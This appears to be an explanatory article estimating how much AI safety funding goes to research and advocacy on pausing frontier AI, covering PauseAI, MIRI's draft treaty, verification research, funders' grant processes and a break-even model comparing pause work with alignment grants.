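# Funding for research on pausing AI, and why donors have been reluctant to give it

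## Pause research and how AI safety work is paid for

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have argued that alignment research will not succeed in time, so companies and governments should slow or halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training of their successors. A few wealthy donors and the organisations that advise them pay for much of the work on AI safety, and advocates of a pause complain that these donors give their cause very little. The complaint is hard to assess as it stands, because people mean different things by a pause and by work on one.

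### Pauses and slowdowns

A pause is a deliberate halt, temporary or indefinite, to training AI models above some level of capability or computing power. A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of frontier development without halting it. The same measure can produce either one. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that an international limit on the size of new training runs would slow development if it were mild and stop it if it were severe.

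*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines the difference between a pause and a slowdown by how a company divides its computing power. Let *i* be the share that serves customers, *x* the share for research that makes models more capable, and *s* the share for safety research, so that *i* + *x* + *s* = 1. A pause sets *x* to zero. In the simplest version, safety research also stops and all computing power goes to serving customers (*i* = 1). In another version, which draws on an argument by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei for using extra time on safety, safety research gets the freed computing power and customers keep their share. A slowdown leaves *x* above zero. The company might have to reserve minimum shares for customers and safety and leave the rest for capability research, or its researchers might have to work with models that lag the best ones by, say, nine months.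 None of these rules shuts down the models people already use.

The best-known proposal, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed. Nine days later, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) denied that the letter implied a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

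Other proposals go much further than six months. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* considers legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. It puts the chance of such restrictions at between 10% and 50%. A donor could support the FLI letter and still think an indefinite pause would be a disaster, so whether a donor supports a pause often depends on which pause is meant.

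### How the dispute began

No coalition of laboratories paused. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the letter's organiser, Anthony Aguirre, was placing his hopes in the British government's upcoming summit.

By then the FLI letter had inspired a campaign. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group's name comes from the letter, according to Fortune (2026). Its first protest was outside Microsoft's Brussels offices on 23 May. PauseAI (2023) said it chose the location because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and asked governments to hold a summit on AI risk and pause development until they were sufficiently prepared.

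Supporters of a pause complained about a lack of money almost at once. In July 2023 a post titled *Apply to CEEALAR to do AGI moratorium work* offered free accommodation, food and a stipend to people who wanted to campaign for a global moratorium but lacked the funds. CEEALAR is a residence for people doing charitable research and projects. In January 2024 a donor looking for others to join him wrote in *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI* that he felt "quite isolated" in giving to this work. These posts are good evidence that supporters of a pause felt short of funders, but very weak evidence about what the funders thought, because neither documents a refusal.

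### Research, verification and advocacy

Pause research is the study of whether, when and how frontier AI development could be slowed or paused. The fullest example comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that began with alignment research and turned towards policy and communications in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability, potentially for decades. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. DeepSeek used about four times as many to train its R1 model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval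 and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

The draft also restricts research, which is its most contentious part. Historically, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year as algorithms improved. If that continued for three years, a permitted training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. A cap on computing power alone would therefore become less effective over time, so Scher and colleagues conclude, with evident reluctance, that the treaty must also stop a narrow set of algorithmic research.

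Some pause research proposes preparing for a possible pause rather than starting one now. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development if they later decide to. Barnett and Scher also list about 400 open research questions on this scenario and its alternatives. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sketches a similar "Pause Button", drawing on nuclear non-proliferation and financial regulation.

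Many questions remain open, including how long one country or company could pause alone before a rival caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate around six months for the United States against China, while *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses about a year. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also gives about twelve months as the longest pause a leader can take alone, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because the model assumes a twelve-month catch-up time.

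Verification research looks for ways to check that companies or states keep an agreement to limit AI development. Checking compliance with the draft treaty would mean finding the world's existing AI chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and inspecting how their owners use them. The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Restrictions on research are harder to check because people can develop ideas without a data centre, so the MIRI team would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. It helps that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

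Verification research counts as part of pause research, but it is also useful to people who don't want a pause, so a funder can pay for it without taking a position on one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reviews ten methods for detecting violations early and reliably. It considers, among other arrangements, a joint international project with the sole legal right to develop advanced AI, which would need inspectors as much as a halt would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by the MIRI team, studies only how to check compliance and leaves open which research a treaty should restrict.

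Donors who fund pause advocacy, meaning campaigning, lobbying or protest, do have to take a position on pausing AI. PauseAI UK is a recent example of such advocacy. It reports that it helped organise a march of around 300 volunteers to Google DeepMind's London headquarters, and according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, it also got 63 UK politicians to sign an open letter.

Donors can judge pause research and pause advocacy differently. In *Debate series*, an online discussion among effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good), one commenter objected that the contributors had argued about whether a pause would be good but had mostly skipped the separate question of whether campaigning for one would do good. Another commenter saw a benefit in asking for a pause, because it signals that the speaker takes the risk seriously. Someone who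 wants a pause may still expect a campaign to backfire. Others may value the campaign for the attention it brings, even if they doubt that governments will ever agree to a pause. In what follows, "pause work" means both pause research and pause advocacy.

### From donor to recipient

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The couple still supply most of its money, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

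If a small group wants to study how a pause treaty might work, someone at Coefficient first has to notice it, because the staff usually find grants through their own research and only sometimes through applications. A staff member then investigates what the group would do, whether its people are capable of it, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. If the grant still looks worthwhile, Coefficient recommends it to a donor, most often Good Ventures, and the donor decides whether to pay. The group can miss out on funding at any of these stages, but if nobody at Coefficient notices it, there is no rejection and no written record.

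Coefficient does run some open calls, but for purposes its staff have chosen in advance, such as training programmes and events. A call to founders of new organisations comes with a list of initiatives it would like to see. Other large funders are harder to approach. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, mostly looks for opportunities itself. The Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, does not answer most of the proposals it gets. Sometimes funding passes through another intermediary. In September 2026, Coefficient handed its programme of grants for career changes to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, along with money to support it.

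Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and Moskovitz joined him for the main round of 2026. Applicants first seek a small, fast Speculation Grant, which guarantees them a place in the next round. SFF then uses what it calls the S-process, in which several evaluators, called Recommenders, study and score the applications and software combines their scores. For the 2026 main round, SFF planned for twelve Recommenders, with six on a general track and three each on tracks for freedom and fairness. A round takes six to eight months.

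The scores in such a system estimate how much good a project would do at different levels of funding. An evaluator might think the first $100,000 for a treaty-research group very valuable, because the group would not exist without it, and the next $400,000 much less so. The software uses everyone's estimates to divide the pot. One evaluator's influence depends on how the estimates are combined. A single believer in pause work can get it funded despite the others' indifference if each evaluator in effect controls part of the money, but would have much less influence if the estimates were averaged. SFF seems to have used some of both methods in 2026, since Manifund lists $10.4 million under a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" beside the sums for the three tracks. The results of the calculation are not binding. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, acknowledged in September 2026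 that some applications had not gone through even though an evaluator had recommended them.

In regranting, a donor gives individual regrantors budgets to spend at their own discretion. On Manifund, a regranting platform Austin Chen founded in 2023, projects post public proposals, regrantors decide independently which to fund, and money can move within days. PauseAI UK has posted a request for core funding there. SFF's Speculation Grants work similarly, with around 40 people each holding roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give away. Regranting makes a large difference to applicants with unpopular proposals, because they have to persuade only one person. Through Coefficient, they have to persuade a staff member, usually that person's colleagues, and then a donor.

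### A small share and too small a share

"Pause work gets little money" can mean that it gets a small share of AI safety funding or that it gets too little. The first can be measured, but the result depends on what counts as pause work. A funder that spends $1 million on protests and $4 million on chip monitoring has given pause work either $1 million or $5 million, depending on whether verification counts. Public records are also incomplete. Manifund notes that a $160 million grant from Coefficient does not appear in Coefficient's own database. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, a report on 327 grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, mention that 52 recipients asked the fund to publish nothing about them.

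To say that pause work gets too little money is to claim that the next dollar would do more good there than where it now goes. This is a judgement about value, so counting grants cannot establish it. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) argues that advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI development is the most promising use of a donation, because alignment research has a disturbingly high chance of failing to solve the problem before superintelligent AI arrives. A reader who rejects that premise could consider pause work's small share of funding generous.

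If the share is small, the cause matters because different causes need different remedies. Here, a deliberate choice means that a funder considered pause work and declined it for reasons. Institutional inertia means that the funder never properly considered it, because of habits, staffing or the way it finds applicants. A better argument could change a deliberate choice, but it wouldn't help a proposal that no one reads. A deliberate choice may still rest on bad reasons, and inertia may produce the right allocation by luck.

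The best evidence that a funder made a deliberate choice about pause work is a dated document comparing it with the alternatives, or a rejection letter that gives reasons. Something close to this exists for Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and for years a leader of Open Philanthropy. He published his views on pausing in *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) in October 2023, after several people had asked for them. He said that he spoke for himself and not for Open Philanthropy, and disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic. The essay shows that a senior figure in the field had thought about a pause, but not whether Open Philanthropy ever weighed a specific grant.

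Inertia is harder to detect. Signs of it include having no staff member responsible for the subject, no call for proposals that would fit it, and applications that got no reply. A change of policy that followed a new hire, with no new argument, would also suggest inertia. Rejection statistics are limited evidence. Bergal and colleagues put the Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate at 50% of the applications it evaluated and 37.4% of all those it received, which implies that the fund dismissed about a quarter of applications at first sight. We can't tell from these rates how many of the dismissed applications concerned a pause, or how much thought went into each dismissal.

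A funder's silence is the hardest case to interpret, because a funder that privately debated pause work for a month looks the same from outside as one that never thought of it. Both explanations can also be true at different points in the funding chain. An adviser may decide against pause work after careful thought and stop looking for it, so the donor never sees a proposal. Even a decision that was sound in 2023 has become a habit by now if no one has reconsidered it since.

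## How much money reaches work on a pause

In 2025, the groups that exist to campaign for a pause received about $400,000. The main funders of AI safety gave about $566 million that year, so these groups got less than 0.1%. If MIRI and a few similar organisations also count as pause work, the share rises to between 1% and 2%, and with verification research it might reach 3% to 5%. The larger figures rely on some generous guesses, because donors mostly give institutes unrestricted money and the institutes rarely publish how they divide it.

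### What the main funders give

Manifund keeps the most useful public tally of AI safety funders. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026, with the main weakness of each.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main weakness of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 2025 includes $85M from a fund for catastrophic risks in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | An estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
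| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 2026 is a target from a recruitment page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 2026 is an upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | 2026 is a target from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Includes some grants outside AI |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | First round only; pools money from other funders |
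| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | An estimate for 2025 and private communications for 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2026 is an estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | 2026 projected from the year so far |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | about $10M | One year's share of a pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2026 projected from the year so far |
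| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 2025 is for its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but some of the money is counted twice. In 2025, for example, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, a new fund that pools money from several donors. Manifund doubts that these overlaps change the overall picture much, and both amounts are small relative to the totals.

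The omissions are larger. Coefficient's public database does not include a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which does technical safety research. FLI has no row in the table, although it lists eight grants worth $7.08 million for 2025. Government programmes and the salaries AI companies pay their own safety researchers are also missing.

Even the published figures can change. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for Coefficient's general catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants. The $12 million difference is about thirty times what the campaign groups received in all of 2025.

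The totals also include money that has not yet been paid and may never be. When Coefficient commits $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, the full sum can appear in the year of the decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations, but about $9.7 million of that was in matching pledges, which recipients get only if they first raise money from other donors.

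A second set of figures from Coefficient shows how fast its giving has grown. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

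This series covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). Policy, where a grant for treaty design would most naturally belong, isn't listed. Coefficient does fund AI policy, and recently hired Caleb Watney to lead that work in Washington, but it gives no total for it here. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether funding for pause research grew too. If it had stayed flat since 2024, its ratio to this portfolio would have fallen to about a sixth of what it was.

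### PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI puts its total budget since 2023 at less than $600,000, or about $200,000 a year over three years, for a network with groups in more than 15 countries. The figure comes from an appeal for donations, where a small budget makes a group look thrifty and underfunded, so audited accounts would be a useful check. In its *Legal Information*, PauseAI Global promises a first annual report within six months of the end of 2025. It will cover the period since February 2024, when PauseAI became a Dutch foundation, so it will not show what the group spent in its first nine months.

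According to a higher figure that circulates second-hand, PauseAI has received €715,000 since 2023, including €422,961 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2025. FLI's *2025 Grants* does not list that grant, but the page covers only some of the year's grants and refers readers to other pages for the rest, so the grant is unconfirmed rather than refuted. Both totals could be right, since a group can receive money in one year and spend it in the next. At 2025 exchange rates, the grant would be worth about $480,000, more than PauseAI's average spending over two years.

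Adding up the budgets of national branches can count the same money twice. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and PauseAI's international body paid for it until mid-2026, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, so its costs up to then are already in the international total. In its later appeal for core funding, PauseAI UK reported having enough money for about three months at its lowest level of spending. The French branch has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll, and PauseAI describes it as self-sustaining, so the $600,000 may leave out some of its income.

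PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile compiled from American tax filings, shows one grant, $100,000 from Manifold for Charity, the legal entity behind Manifund. The 2024 filing lists the grant's purpose as PauseAI US's work up to the middle of 2025. These filings don't cover all of the organisation's funding, because they leave out gifts from individuals. PauseAI US has also mentioned several Speculation Grants from SFF, and none appears in the profile under SFF's name. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026), published in May, lists a $200,000 grant from the institute.

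A reasonable estimate for 2025 is $200,000 for PauseAI and the same for PauseAI US, if the $100,000 grant covered half a year and the group raised the same amount for the other half. The two campaign groups' total of $400,000 is 0.07% of $566 million. If FLI did give PauseAI €422,961 that year, the total rises to nearly $700,000, or 0.12%. Tripling the original $400,000 to allow for unrecorded gifts gives 0.2%.

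The groups do more work than their budgets suggest, because volunteers do much of it. Maxime Fournes, who now runs PauseAI, worked for it full-time for two years without pay. But money still limits what the groups can attempt. In mid-2026 PauseAI had enough to last until October, and it wanted $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to carry out its plans for growth, or about $3.5 million to expand in every area. The largest of these budgets would be 0.2% of what the main funders expect to give in 2026.

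### MIRI, ControlAI and similar groups

MIRI has a much larger budget than the campaign groups. MIRI (2025) describes its governance work as finding out "how to effectively halt the development of superintelligence" and engaging with policymakers and think tanks. This is fairly pure pause research. Its communications team also tries to alarm the public about superintelligence, which could count as either pause advocacy or general education about AI risk.

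MIRI (2024) expected to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025, but was highly uncertain because it didn't know how many people it would hire. The figure covers the whole organisation, and MIRI doesn't break it down by team. If half went to pause work, that would be about $3.4 million, more than eight times the estimate for PauseAI and PauseAI US combined.

This spending is poor evidence of what donors wanted in 2025. MIRI had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019 and was still funded partly by large gifts from 2020 and 2021. Those donors gave before MIRI turned to policy, so their money may have paid for pause research they had not chosen to fund.

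The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in its 2025 round, of which $1.392 million was a matching pledge. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. By April 2026 it had raised about $1.8 million in donations and $1.6 million in matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The matching funds and SFF's recommendation are so close in size that they are almost certainly the same money, so adding SFF's $1.6 million to the fundraiser's $3.4 million would count it twice.

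In its 2025 round, SFF also recommended $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and has promoted slowing its development. The institute also works on other kinds of regulation, so it is debatable whether this money counts as pause advocacy. Adding it to half of MIRI's expected spending and the $400,000 for the campaign groups gives a 2025 total of $5.4 million, or about 1% of funding. Counting all of MIRI's expected spending raises the total to $8.8 million, or 1.6%.

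The biggest gap in this estimate is ControlAI, which briefs politicians on the danger of extinction from AI. It is not in SFF's 2025 recommendations or the FLI grants listed for that year, so its income must come from elsewhere. But adding one percentage point to the share would take about $5.7 million, and the total would still be below 3% even if ControlAI's budget were as large as MIRI's.

Counting only grants to other groups also leaves out what funders spend on their own campaigning. FLI, for example, published the 2023 letter and employs people to influence AI policy. The 1% to 2% estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although some of the money counted here for MIRI and the AI Policy Institute surely paid for other things.

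### SFF's grants as a test of definitions

SFF publishes a list of recipients and amounts, which can show how much the definition of pause work matters. One observer read the websites of all 89 recipients in the 2025 round and assigned each to one or two causes. About $29.4 million, or 86% of the money, went to AI. Biosecurity received about $2.6 million, other global catastrophic risks about $0.2 million, and a mixture of other causes, including longevity and forecasting, about $2.1 million.

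The AI figure is the midpoint between a low estimate of $28.2 million and a high estimate of $30.6 million. For the low estimate, the observer counted only grants to recipients that clearly worked mainly on AI. For the high estimate, he also counted the full grants to organisations that did some AI work alongside something else. The estimates are close enough that the method's imprecision hardly matters. But "AI" here includes everything from mathematical alignment research to journalism, so the breakdown doesn't show how much went to pause work.

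Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is on the round's list of recipients, so under a strict definition of work on a pause, the share of funding is zero. Including MIRI, the third-largest recipient, raises the share to 4.7%, and adding the AI Policy Institute, the second-largest, raises it to 9.4%.

The largest was the AI Futures Project, with $2.035 million. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress with two endings, one in which the United States slows down. Whether this counts as pause research is debatable, because the project studies whether and how a slowdown might happen, but most of its work is forecasting. Including it would take the share to 15%. Two people using the same SFF list could reach figures fifteen percentage points apart without either making an error, depending on what they count as pause research.

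It would also be misleading to judge the whole field by one fund such as SFF. Its 2025 round was about 6% of the money in Manifund's table. If SFF had given a tenth of that round to pause work and every other funder had given none, pause work would have received 0.6% of the total.

### Verification research

Funding for verification research is the hardest part to measure because few institutes work only on verification. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* records a separate 2024 round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms built into AI chips that let the owner prove how the chips are being used. This is about as close as a funder gets to paying for verification directly. The GTR AI Safety Fund, launched by the German investor Jan Beckers in September 2026, includes international agreements and verification among its subjects.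 It will spend €50 million over three to seven years, but that money must also cover five other subjects.

Most of the relevant money goes to larger institutes as general support. In SFF's 2025 round, four organisations that have worked on checking compliance or monitoring chips received $2.66 million between them:

- RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, $1.022 million
- the Centre for the Governance of AI, $756,000
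- the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, $572,000
- the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, $311,000

These institutes study many other aspects of AI policy, so only part of this money paid for verification research. If a quarter of it did, that would be about 1.9% of SFF's round. If the other funders gave the same proportion to verification, the field received about $11 million for it in 2025. If half of the institutes' money paid for verification, the total would be about $22 million.

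Both assumptions could be wrong. SFF's donor, Jaan Tallinn, is unusually interested in controls on AI hardware, so other funders may well give less. But the estimate also leaves out the verification research that governments and universities pay for. It still gives a sense of scale and can be combined with the earlier figures.

| What counts as pause work | How the amount is reached | Amount in 2025 | Share of $566M |
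|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign groups only | PauseAI and PauseAI US, $200,000 each | $0.4M | 0.07% |
| Campaign groups, MIRI and the AI Policy Institute | Half of MIRI's expected spending | $5.4M | 1.0% |
| The same organisations | All of MIRI's expected spending | $8.8M | 1.6% |
| The same, with verification research | Half of MIRI; $11M for verification | $16M | 2.9% |
| The same, with verification research | All of MIRI; $22M for verification | $31M | 5.4% |

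Changing the definition of work on a pause multiplies its share of AI safety funding by forty or more. Correcting the total for AI safety makes much less difference. For example, removing Coefficient's $85 million catastrophic-risk fund from the total would raise the share in the second row only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

The higher rows are also weaker evidence of donors' attitudes to a pause, because at least two-thirds of the money in the last two is for verification research, which donors can support without wanting a pause. The 1% to 2% range seems the most informative about whether donors avoid pause work, because it includes serious research on halting AI development but excludes verification.

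### What grant databases can and cannot settle

In principle, searching a complete database for every grant related to a pause could replace these estimates. Manifund launched a grant database called *Trace* in August 2026, and by November it covered $3.5 billion in AI safety funding and more than 4,900 grants. But its compilers warn that AI assigned most of the cause labels, which may be wrong, and that some totals are their own guesses for funders that don't report their donations.

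Such guesses could miss large grants from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Trace estimates that the fund has given away $47 million since it began, but lists individual grants for only 9% of that. A pause group could have received several times PauseAI's annual budget from the remaining $43 million without the grant appearing in the data. Estimates of the fund's total for 2026 also differ, with Trace putting it at $25 million and Manifund's own bulletin at $40 million. The $15 million difference is nearly three times the $5.4 million that campaign groups, half of MIRI and the AI Policy Institute account for in 2025.

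Sorting grants would still take judgement with better data, because a funder's stated purpose may not show what the recipient wants. FLI describes its grant to PauseAI US as support to "raise public awareness and build community engagement for responsible AI development". Because the word "pause" appears only in the recipient's name, someone sorting grants by description would probably file this one under public education, even though PauseAI US is about as clear an example of pause advocacy as exists.

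Researchers can also easily overcount pause funding. Most of SFF's grants are for "general support", so labeling them by recipient would count MIRI's entire grant as pause work, including whatever MIRI spends on its office and its remaining alignment research. Asking recipients how they divide their time would improve the estimate more than refining the labels. MIRI's accounts, split by team, would considerably narrow the estimate in the middle rows of the table.

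### Researchers and advocates

The head of an American advocacy group tried to measure the balance by counting people instead. He looked at AI governance, which concerns laws and institutions rather than technical research, and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

Working from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, he counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people with titles such as "communications director" or "government relations associate" as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisations did. He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees, most professors, and people who mainly recruit or train others.

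Some of these choices lowered the ratio of researchers to advocates and others raised it. He excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, and counting them as researchers would have raised the ratio to 4.0. He also excluded the ten people at his own group, who were about to lose their jobs for lack of money. If all ten were advocates, including them would have lowered the ratio to 3.1. He estimated that allowing for researchers who also talk to politicians would give about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still nearly 3 to 1.

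There are two better reasons to be cautious about the count. He sorted people by what he called a snap judgement and did not publish the list, so others can't check the borderline cases without asking him for it. He also had a stake in the result, since most of the field's institutional donors had turned his group down and he wanted them to move money from research to advocacy. Neither point shows that the count is wrong, and he would have had to misclassify quite a few people to turn an even split into a ratio above 3 to 1.

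Even so, the count covers people who promote any form of AI regulation, and many of the 56 would reject a pause. It is therefore only a rough upper limit on the number of professional pause advocates in the United States, and it excludes unpaid protesters. If each advocate costs $200,000 a year including overheads, which is an assumption, all 56 together cost about $11 million, or 2% of the $566 million. Paid advocates of a pause would account for only a fraction of that cost.

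The count also complicates the claim that pause research is severely underfunded. AI governance research employs far more people than advocacy does, and a funder willing to pay 200 governance researchers is not averse to funding work on regulation. Some of those researchers could study a treaty without a new organisation or fund, but job titles don't show how many do.

### Compared with alignment research

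Alignment research gets much more money than work on a pause. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research worldwide. The project began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and has grown to £27 million, or about $36 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about sixty times the total budget PauseAI reports since it was founded. OpenAI's contribution alone, £5.6 million, is worth more than the $5.4 million estimated for the campaign groups, half of MIRI and the AI Policy Institute in 2025.

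Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is a larger example than the Alignment Project and about thirty times that $5.4 million. Coefficient also gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, and approved the grant 12 days after its first conversation with him. That grant was larger than the most ambitious annual budget PauseAI has asked for.

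Some of this imbalance is expected, because alignment research needs expensive computing power and competes with AI companies for staff, while protests do not. A treaty team of ten people could not sensibly spend $160 million. The funding gap therefore overstates the gap in how many projects each kind of work can support. But these higher costs hardly explain why a group with branches in 15 countries struggles to raise $300,000.

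Money for pause work grew in 2026. Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million and an anonymous donor gave it $2.9 million. These two gifts total $12.9 million, more than twice the $5.4 million estimated for 2025. Together with the December fundraiser, they roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI names Moskovitz himself as the donor, so his gift may not appear in Manifund's table.

Yet pause work's share of funding barely changed, because funding for everything else grew too. Even if MIRI spent the whole $12.9 million on pause work within the year, that would be 0.7% of the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, and MIRI plans to make the money last for several years. The gifts also went to one organisation with 25 years of donor contacts, while PauseAI and PauseAI UK were both appealing in the same months for enough money to keep their staff.

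Alignment researchers are also turned down for funding, even though donors favour their part of the field most. The Alignment Project's first round drew more than 800 applications, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in ten. A rejected proposal or a small budget is therefore weak evidence that donors are hostile to a pause.

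## The judgement that other work does more good

A funder can think a pause would be good and still decline to pay for work on one, because it expects the same money to do more good elsewhere. This is a good reason, but it is also easy to give after the fact, since a funder can nearly always point to something it preferred. To tell whether the judgement is sound, we need to know how funders compare options and what they have to assume about a pause.

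### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Grantmakers influenced by effective altruism usually compare problems on three measures. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little money and staff the problem already attracts. Defined carefully, they multiply together:

good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

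The last term is neglectedness. An extra $1 million increases funding by 20% in a field that has $5 million, but by only 0.2% in one that has $500 million. If the two fields were equal in scale and tractability, the next dollar would do a hundred times as much good in the smaller one. Pause work gets roughly 1% of AI safety funding, so a funder who applied the formula mechanically would pass it over only if it scored about a hundred times worse on scale and tractability combined.

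Neglectedness is a reason to examine pause work closely, but it isn't enough to show that the work deserves the money. The formula is most reliable when every 1% of extra resources solves about the same share of the problem, and a treaty may not work like that. Governments either sign it or don't, and a campaign may achieve nothing until it is large enough for them to notice. A field can also be small because capable people looked at it and gave up.

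### A break-even example

A funder can compare individual grants more directly. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that an alignment grant would cut it by 0.01 points. A grant of the same size for pause work would reduce the risk equally if it raised the chance of a pause by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 5.1%, because 0.1% of 10 points is 0.01 points.

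Pause work might also do harm, for example by costing AI safety groups their access to officials. If the expected harm is 0.0025 points of risk, the pause grant has to make up for that too, and must raise the chance of a pause by 0.125 points. In general, the required increase is

*p* = (*a* + *h*) / *d*

where *a* is the reduction in risk from the alignment grant, *h* is the expected harm from the pause grant, and *d* is the reduction in risk from a pause.

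| Assumption | *d* | *a* | *h* | Required increase in the chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 points |
| Pause work does some harm | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.125 points |
| Alignment research is also a tenth as effective | 10 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.035 points |
| A pause is a tenth as useful instead | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 1.25 points |
| A pause makes things worse | below 0 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | No increase is enough |

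If each grant is $1 million, the starting example requires campaigners to raise the chance of a pause by one percentage point for every $10 million they spend. There is no record of earlier AI pauses to learn from, so a funder can only guess whether campaigners could achieve that rate.

People also disagree about the other inputs. Supporters of a pause tend to think *a* is tiny, because they expect alignment research to fail or to finish too late. Opponents tend to think *d* is small or negative. There is even disagreement about how much risk there is to reduce. In 2023 Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies developed advanced AI soon and on the current course. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, put the risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1% to 2%, which would be too low for a pause to remove 10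 percentage points of risk.

The total risk matters less than it seems, though. Someone who thinks the risk is a tenth as large should probably also think an alignment grant removes a tenth as much risk, and then the two changes cancel out. The harm from pause work stays the same size, so it counts for more. With *d* at 1, *a* at 0.001 and *h* at 0.0025, the pause grant has to raise the chance of a pause by 0.35 percentage points.

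### Whether a pause would hold back alignment research

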